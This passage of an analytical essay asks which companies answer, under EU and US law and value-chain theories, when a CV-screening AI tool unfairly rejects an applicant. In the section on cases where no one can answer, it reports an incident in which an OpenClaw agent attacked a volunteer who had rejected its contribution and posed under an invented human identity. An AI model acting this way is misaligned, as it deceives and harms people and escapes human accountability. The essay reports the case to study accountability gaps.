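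One difficulty is that Porter drew his chain for one firm, whereas some of the duties in the grid involve two or more. For example, the cell for liability when a model goes into use refers to joint liability between a provider and the company that integrates its product. The CV tool would need a linked grid for each company. Another difficulty is that a full version of Casanovas's scheme would be complicated, although he warns against making risk analysis more complex.

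The meaning of "value" also varies. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership notes that people usually understand it in a narrow economic sense but can extend it to include "values", meaning ethical and moral concerns. Rights don't accumulate along a chain as economic value does, so excellent data protection at the start does not make up for discrimination at the end.

Measurement is the hardest problem. Casanovas says that indicators and thresholds can show how far a chain complies with the law. He presents the chain, with its thresholds and a dashboard of indicators, as a common language for EU financial rules, but leaves defining the thresholds and building the dashboard to future work. Casanovas and Noriega reject a strict separation between computer science, which treats value as a matter of experience, and economics and management, which measure it. They argue that both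 approaches are empirical, so it should be possible to find metrics for ethical and legal chains too.

Measuring fairness at the end of the CV tool's chain would be fairly easy. If 12 per cent of applicants without gaps in their work history get an interview, but only 3.6 per cent of those with gaps do, the ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.30, where 1 would mean equal treatment. US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 between protected groups as evidence of adverse impact, so a similar threshold is possible here.

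It is harder to divide the shortfall among the stages. Suppose that someone reruns the process with corrected labels, without the employer's hidden cut-off, and with both changes. The ratios are:

| | No hidden cut-off | Hidden cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrected labels** | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| **Original labels** | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Fairness falls by 0.65 between the best case and what actually happened. If the analyst starts from the best case and brings back the original labels first, the labels account for 0.25 of the fall and the cut-off for 0.40. If the analyst brings back the cut-off first, it accounts for only 0.05 and the labels for 0.60. Each fault's share depends on the order because the two faults make each other worse.

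Averaging the two orders gives 0.425 to the labels and 0.225 to the cut-off. Economists call this kind of average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable convention, but lawmakers would have to choose it, and it might not match how a court thinks about fault. Value added is simpler because each payment, such as the 4 the contractor receives, goes to only one recipient.

A company could still use the grid now as a checklist, because checking whether a register of challenges exists requires no threshold. But Casanovas has not yet supplied the evidence needed to support his claim that the chain can measure compliance the way an economic chain measures value.

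### Lorente's triple helix

Casanovas keeps the chain model but changes what flows through it. Lorente (2025), in *Value Creation and Value Capture in AI*, argues that the chain is a poor model for AI. In Lorente's view, even Porter's wider "value system" does not account for the fact that AI's main inputs work in parallel instead of one after another, or that AI creates political, social and cultural value as well as money.

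One of Lorente's examples is the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which Microsoft supplied computing power and received special access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI needed that computing power throughout its work, so Microsoft's role was not a single step in a sequence.

Lorente illustrates value that money doesn't measure with a thought experiment by Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture. Two societies are identical except that one has Wikipedia, and they have the same gross domestic product (GDP) because nobody pays to read Wikipedia. This is slightly exaggerated, since GDP includes the cost of a charity's paid staff, but that cost is tiny compared with what readers gain.

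Lorente replaces the chain with three strands that twist around each other over time, which he calls a triple helix. They are data, architecture (the algorithms and the design of the model) and compute, meaning computing power and the hardware behind it. AI appears where all three meet in a particular social setting. Lorente proposes to study this in three phases:

- **Ontology:** list the actors, the strands and the relations between them at one moment.
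- **Kinematics:** follow how these change over time.
- **Dynamics:** identify the forces behind the changes, such as funding, regulation or public acceptance.

The idea of strands works well for the history of AI. Lorente attributes the field's "winters", periods when funding and interest dried up, partly to strands that developed at different speeds, as when researchers had promising algorithms but too little data or computing power. A chain that runs from supplier to customer has no obvious place for that explanation.

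In the CV tool, the data strand contains the US firm's training text, the Kenyan labels and the applicants' CVs. The architecture strand contains the model's design and the French company's scoring rule. The compute strand contains the chips and the cloud host's machines. The host is involved both when the French company retrains the model and each time the tool ranks an applicant, which a list of stages could easily hide.

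The helix doesn't show who should be responsible for the retrained model's weights, because they come from all three strands. The Dutch employer's hidden cut-off belongs to none of the strands, so it would count as part of the social setting, along with public opinion and government policy, even though a specific company chose it.

Lorente raises accountability only in the closing lines, where he suggests that the analysis would allow people to allocate it among the actors. He doesn't explain how to derive duties from the strands. The helix still contains chains, since Lorente says each strand has its own supply chains and value systems. It seems best suited to explaining why AI develops as it does and who gains from it, but a regulator would still need to trace who supplied what to whom.

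### One name for everything

Many writers on AI policy, including those at the Ada Lovelace Institute, avoid these disputes by using "supply chain" for all of it. There is a good legal argument for this usage, because the law assigns duties by role. The French company has a provider's duties because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. Changing the title of Article 25 to "Responsibilities along the AI supply chain" would not change anyone's duties.

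The term "supply chain" also avoids confusion between "value" and "values", and it can be used broadly. Cen and colleagues' map of the AI supply chain would look the same if it were called a map of the "AI value chain".

The defence is weaker when legislators are still deciding which roles to create. Attard-Frost and Widder point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor Canada's proposed law, which has since lapsed, set requirements for the hardware behind AI. They attribute this to an incomplete theory of the value chain that concentrates on software. The laws' focus on product safety may explain the gap at least as well. But a legislator who thinks only about software may never consider whether chipmakers should have duties.

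The choice between these terms matters when it sets the limits of a legal duty. For example, replacing "supply chain" with "value chain" in the EU Chips Act's crisis rules would let the Commission demand information from a company that builds servers for a cloud host.

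## Who answers for one AI system under each chain

Suppose an accountant applies for a job at the Dutch employer. She is well qualified, but her CV has a two-year gap from when she had cancer. The tool learned from its labels to treat gaps as a weakness, and it gives her 52 out of 100. The employer hides every CV below 60, so no recruiter sees hers.

Several companies helped to cause this, but a company can cause harm without having to answer for it. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to AI. The definition also fits the accountant's case, because the actor and the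 forum differ from chain to chain.

### Four chains, four answers

Under the AI Act, the French company answers as provider for the tool's design, including the labels, bias tests and instructions. The Dutch employer answers as deployer for how it uses the tool. The US firm answers separately to the European Commission for its model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) discusses nearly the same case and also treats a software firm that builds a general model into an HR screening system as the provider. These roles can shift if someone rebrands, modifies or repurposes the tool.

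For the tool itself, the companies answer to a national market surveillance authority, which can order corrections, ban the tool or fine them. It can't do this yet, because the high-risk rules for hiring start in December 2027. Even then, as Teichmann notes, the fines will not compensate the people harmed. Article 86 of the Act gives the accountant a right to have the employer explain the tool's role in its decision, but no right to an interview or money.

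**Due diligence law.** Suppose the Dutch employer is a supermarket group with 20,000 staff and a turnover of €6 billion, large enough to be covered by the EU's due diligence directive. The French company, with 60 staff, is far too small to be covered. From July 2029 the supermarket group will have to look for harm among the business partners behind its goods and services. If the supplier of its recruiting software counts as one of those partners, the search could reach the Kenyan contractor, two tiers up.

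Companies have often denied responsibility for work they outsource. In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researcher David Widder writes that OpenAI disavowed responsibility for the low pay and poor conditions of the people who labelled traumatic content for ChatGPT, on the grounds that it had outsourced the work. Nike at first responded the same way to reports of sweatshops.

The directive probably doesn't help the accountant. Even if the French company were large enough to be covered, its chain would end before its customer used the tool. The supermarket group's own operations fall under the directive, whose list of harms includes unequal treatment in employment. But the labour conventions cited in that list do not name disability, so her argument would be weak.

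**Supply chain security law.** This law holds companies responsible if they could tamper with a component. Suppose a US federal agency buys the tool and learns that someone has bribed the Kenyan labellers to mark down graduates of one university. The agency could exclude the French company from its contracts under the US statutes on supply chain risk. In the accountant's case, nobody answers for her rejection under this law, because the labellers followed the French company's instructions and nobody tampered with anything.

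Under **Porter's chain**, the French company's managers answer to its owners for the margin and to the Dutch employer for the product. The employer is pleased with its shorter list, but no one answers to the accountant.

| Chain | Who answers | To whom | For what | What the accountant gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI value chain (AI Act) | French company and Dutch employer | National authority | Design and use of the tool | An explanation |
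| Global value chain (due diligence law) | Any company above the size threshold | National authority, and courts under national law | Harm to the Kenyan labellers | Probably nothing |
| Supply chain (US security law) | Any supplier that could tamper with a component | The agency buying the tool | The risk of sabotage | Nothing |
| Generic value chain (Porter) | The French company's managers | Owners and buyers | Margin and quality | Nothing |

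### The Product Liability Directive

Compensation for the accountant is a matter for liability law, which none of these four answers covers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, entitles people to compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product that injures them, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Some older summaries are a day out because they predate a May 2026 correction to that date.

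Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The French company is therefore the manufacturer of the CV tool.

The accountant still has no claim, because the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under recital 24, discrimination, privacy breaches and pure economic loss do not by themselves create liability. If the rejection had caused her a medically recognised depression, that would count as an injury. She would then have to prove that the tool was defective, which under the directive means unsafe, and that the defect made her ill. If she succeeded, she would be compensated for the losses that the illness caused, but not for the salary of the job she didn't get.

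The directive's rules on shared liability are easier to explain with a product that can injure someone. Suppose the same companies make an app that tells patients how to take their medicines. It gives a patient the wrong dose, causing €100,000 in losses.

- **The French company** is liable as manufacturer, including for defects in the components it built into the app.
- **The US model firm** is liable as the manufacturer of a component if its model made the app defective. Because the firm is outside the EU, the patient can also sue whoever imported the model.
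- **The cloud host** is probably in a similar position. A digital service that a product needs in order to work counts as a component if the manufacturer controls its integration.
- **The Kenyan contractor** is harder to place. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, and labels are information. Even if a court counted them as a component, the contractor would have a defence if the defect came from the French company's instructions.

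The patient can claim the full €100,000 from any of the liable companies, and no contract between them can reduce that right. If the French company pays, it can seek a contribution from the others under national law. If a court holds the US firm 60 per cent responsible, for example, the French company can recover €60,000 from it. If the French company has waived its right to a contribution in a contract with a small software supplier, it recovers nothing from that supplier.

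Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. If a clinic retrains the app on its own records without the French company's consent and gives it to patients, the clinic is probably liable for the result. The clinic has a defence if the defect lies in a part that the retraining didn't affect. Where product safety law has a test for "substantial" modification, the directive uses that test, so a court would probably look to the AI Act.

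If the French company agreed to let the host replace the model with a newer version, the company cannot escape liability by showing that the app was safe when first sold. The volunteers who maintain free code libraries are exempt, but the French company is liable for any defect their code introduces into the app.

The directive also helps injured people with evidence. They must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. The accountant would need the same help but can't use these rules.

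### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. Its announcement gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists the main provisions, which would have let courts request evidence from AI providers, reduced what claimants had to prove, and created a presumption of causation under certain conditions.

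If the French company had never done the bias testing of its labels that the AI Act will require, a court could have presumed under the proposal that this failure led to the accountant's score of 52. The company would then have had to show that it didn't. The accountant would still have had to prove that she lost the job because of the score.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would likely withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It made the withdrawal official that October. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, also argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states. But without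 it, 27 sets of national rules still govern fault claims about AI.

After the withdrawal, national courts decide whether a breach of the AI Act counts as fault and whether a claimant may see how a company trained and tested its system. In June 2026, Teichmann still treated the proposal as pending and relied on it to link breaches of the AI Act to compensation for victims. EU law has no such link for discrimination.

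The accountant's best claim is against the employer. EU law has banned discrimination against disabled people in employment since 2000, including through apparently neutral rules that disadvantage them without good reason. If a court accepts that her illness was a disability, she has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. The most useful fact would be how rarely the employer interviewed applicants with gaps compared with the others, but only the employer has those figures. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to information about the hiring process, although an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count against it.

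Another applicant scores 52 because his last employer went bankrupt and he spent two years looking for work. EU equality law doesn't list unemployment as a protected ground, so it probably gives him no claim against the hiring employer. A fine under the AI Act might lead to changes in the tool for later applicants, but he would get nothing from it.

### How responsibility gets lost between companies

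Even where the law names a company, someone has to trace the fault to it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see. A company generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but may know nothing about anyone further away. The Dutch employer knows the French company and may have heard of its cloud host. The US model firm knows its host and perhaps the French company, but not which employers use the tool or how.

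Cobbe and colleagues add that contracts can disguise who is in control. Under EU data protection law, the "controller" of personal data has the main duties, and a "processor" acts only on the controller's instructions. AI service providers usually describe themselves as processors and their customers as controllers, although the providers designed the system and don't let customers negotiate the terms. The Court of Justice determines who the controller is from the facts rather than the contract, but only after someone has complained or sued.

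*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* is a conceptual paper and does not measure how far along the chain companies can see. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a technical form of this horizon in system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a language model before any user writes to it. Each organisation along the chain can add its own instructions but sees only the ones it added. Suppose the French company tells the model to ignore gaps in employment, and the Dutch employer tells it to prefer "candidates with a steady record". Neither knows about the other's instruction, and each could honestly report that its own looks harmless.

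*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may not know of a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may be unaware of it, or it may arise only when technologies from several suppliers interact. Disclosure rules deal only with the first, so someone has to test the finished system to find the other two kinds of risk.

#### What engineers think their job is

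Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that dealing with it was the job of someone elsewhere in the chain.

One of them, who worked on general-purpose tools, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. Another had built a translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the components because others had written them, and he expected the client who deployed the system to deal with bias. A third said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI.

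Widder and Nafus trace this attitude largely to modularity, building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. Modularity speeds up the work but also encourages engineers to treat harm as outside their part. This is risky if the parts are not really separate. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, the stakeholder analysis of AI supply chains, finds that these chains lack the modularity and redundancies of conventional ones. A bias in the US firm's model would pass directly into the French company's tool.

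Some interviewees described exceptions. One company cancelled a contract after press reports about how a customer was using its software. An engineer whose team had a project to track garment workers watched video of the workers' 15-hour days, and the team neglected the project until the client lost interest. Concern for reputation and direct contact with the people affected could therefore overcome the habit of passing responsibility along.

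Widder and Nafus recruited a small sample, partly through their own contacts, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. But the engineers' reasoning does match the law's weak points. If the French company assumes that the US firm has dealt with bias, and the US firm assumes that its customers will, the accountant's low score results from two reasonable-sounding assumptions.

#### Whom to complain to

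*From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) looks at the chain from the side of the people it affects. It is a proposal for a workshop on contesting AI decisions, so it raises questions and reports no findings. Its main question is whom people should complain to, and who has to respond, when several companies have shaped a decision. It cites the British students who protested in 2020 against an algorithm that set their exam grades. Those students knew which government had adopted the algorithm, while the accountant may not know that anyone other than the employer took part in the decision.

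Balayn and colleagues also want to include complaints about the early stages of the chain, such as working conditions and data centres. Residents in Chile, Ireland and the Netherlands have protested against new data centres even though they were not the subject of any AI decision.

In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed four principles for sharing out responsibility: transparency, incentivisation, efficacy and accountability. It wants regulators to make some forms of transparency compulsory. It also warns that small companies selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. To show why incentives matter, its report cites illegally mined Brazilian gold that may have ended up in phones and tablets even though the technology companies had codes of conduct for their suppliers.

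#### Cases where no one can answer

Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try. They identified 20 conditions that produce this result by reviewing 15 papers and reanalysing 27 interviews with AI professionals from an earlier project. They found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out long tasks by itself. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent used an invented human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so the only visible actor was a program, which cannot be sued or punished.

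The argument is persuasive for OpenClaw, but "impossible" holds only under the current arrangement, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. A law requiring every agent to have a registered operator would change that arrangement. The CV tool is different because all seven companies have names and addresses. The accountant's problem is a lack of evidence and of a suitable claim.

### Four tests for dividing responsibility

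Teichmann offers four tests for deciding who should have a duty:

- **Control:** who decides how this part of the system works?
- **Foreseeability:** who could reasonably have expected the harm?
- **Benefit:** who profits from the system?
- **Capability:** who has the skills, resources and access to prevent the harm?

Three of the possible causes of the accountant's rejection give these results:

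| Cause | Control | Foreseeability | Benefit | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training text linked unbroken employment with merit | US firm | US firm for bias in general, French company for bias in hiring | Both | US firm can retrain the model, French company can test the tool |
| The labels marked gaps as a weakness | French company | French company | French company | French company |
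| The employer hid CVs below 60 | Dutch employer | Dutch employer, and the French company if it built the setting | Dutch employer | Dutch employer |

The tests give the same result for the labels and nearly the same result for the cut-off, but different results for the training text. Teichmann doesn't rank the tests in general, but for a dispute between a model's original developer and a company that fine-tuned it, he suggests asking who controls the disputed part and can fix it. That would point to the US firm, whereas the AI Act makes the French company responsible for the whole tool.

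Teichmann thinks this division of duties leaves no company with tasks it cannot carry out. In 2023, however, Cobbe and colleagues warned that the draft Act could make companies several steps downstream responsible for training and testing they had no part in. Such companies could never comply and would have an incentive to pretend they did.

The final Act addresses some of this criticism by giving model providers their own duties. Whether the rest is valid depends on the task. The French company can't examine the US firm's training text, but it can take 1,000 CVs, remove the gaps from a copy of each and compare the scores. If the copies score 15 points higher on average, the company knows that the tool penalises gaps, even if it doesn't know why. It can then retrain the tool or stop selling it. The company could therefore meet a duty to find and correct the bias, but not a duty to explain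 where it came from.

Benefit is the least useful of the four tests, because every company in the chain gains something from the tool. Benefiting is a reason to make a company pay, but it doesn't identify who could have prevented the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends a similar list that leaves out benefit: contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm.

### Three mistakes that come from confusing the chains

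McDonald's can make its potato growers meet its standards because they need its business. The French company has no such power over the US firm. It is a small customer with a single supplier, and the US firm can refuse its questions. A legislator who pictured every value chain like McDonald's might make the French company guarantee the quality of the US firm's training text, and the company would then have to sign a guarantee it couldn't check or leave the market. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) makes a related point about suppliers that a provider may not even be able to identify. The think tank proposes passing information through existing direct contracts and giving the most sensitive material only to regulators.

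**Harm outside every chain.** Suppose the Kenyan labellers work 12-hour shifts for very low pay, and the tool's only buyer is a Dutch firm with 900 staff. The AI Act leaves the labellers' pay to other laws, and neither the Dutch firm nor the French company is large enough for the due diligence directive to apply. The security statutes cover only tampering, and in Porter's scheme low pay just reduces the French company's costs. A legislator who saw "value chain" in the AI Act might assume that the Act covers the labellers, while one working on the Act might assume that due diligence law does. Kenyan labour law still applies to the contractor, but none of its customers has to answer for the labellers' conditions.

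Now suppose the buyer is the supermarket group with 20,000 staff. The French company asks the Kenyan contractor how its staff made the labels, because the AI Act requires it to look for bias. The supermarket group asks about hours and pay because of the due diligence directive. Both need to know about the 12-hour shifts, the French company because tired people make worse labels. If each regulator designs its own form for "the value chain", the contractor has to report the same shifts twice, in different formats, and may have to do so again for every large customer. The two laws have different purposes and both questions are reasonable, but a shared form would remove most of the duplication, which comes from treating one contract as two chains.

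### Does the chain's name matter?

One objection is that lawyers can work out all of these answers from the duties that each law gives to particular companies, without the word "chain". CERRE (2025) describes the AI Act's architecture as a three-layer value chain of model providers, system providers, and deployers or other operators. In that description, the roles define the chain. Balayn and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "AI value chain" and "AI supply chain" interchangeably, although two of the co-authors, Attard-Frost and Widder, argued in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* that the two are different structures.

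One reply is that legal roles do not settle every case. If the agent version of the CV tool searches the web and confuses an applicant with a fraudster of the same name, it is unclear whether the search company counts as a supplier that needs a written agreement under Article 25 of the AI Act. EU courts interpret unclear provisions by their wording, context and purpose, so the article's title, "Responsibilities along the AI value chain", could affect the answer. A judge who thought of a chain as a series of purchases might leave the search company out, while one who shared Attard-Frost and Widder's view of value chains as networks of everyone who contributes resources might include it.

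The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic also gives the reply some support, since a court that took "supply chain risk" to mean only secret tampering would have decided differently. But that dispute was mostly about the statute's list of harmful acts, and the idea of a supply chain mattered little to it.

Widder and Nafus want engineers to move from "supply chain" to "value chain" thinking, because they believe that engineers who see other people's code as delivered goods feel no responsibility for what happens to it. Their interviews show that engineers pass responsibility along, but not that a different term would change this. The causes they identify, such as divided work and pressure to grow, would remain whatever the term.

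The objection is better supported. Each answer in the accountant's case depends on a role, a size threshold or a type of damage, and would stay the same if every law used the same word for its chain. The reply identifies real gaps, but the undefined term in Article 25's title gives a judge little help in filling them. Teichmann's tests help more, and under them the French company is responsible for the mistake, whatever a court decides about the written agreement. The search company controls its results but doesn't know that anyone is using them to rank applicants. The French company chose to let its agent rely on those results and could have made it check that an article was about the right person.
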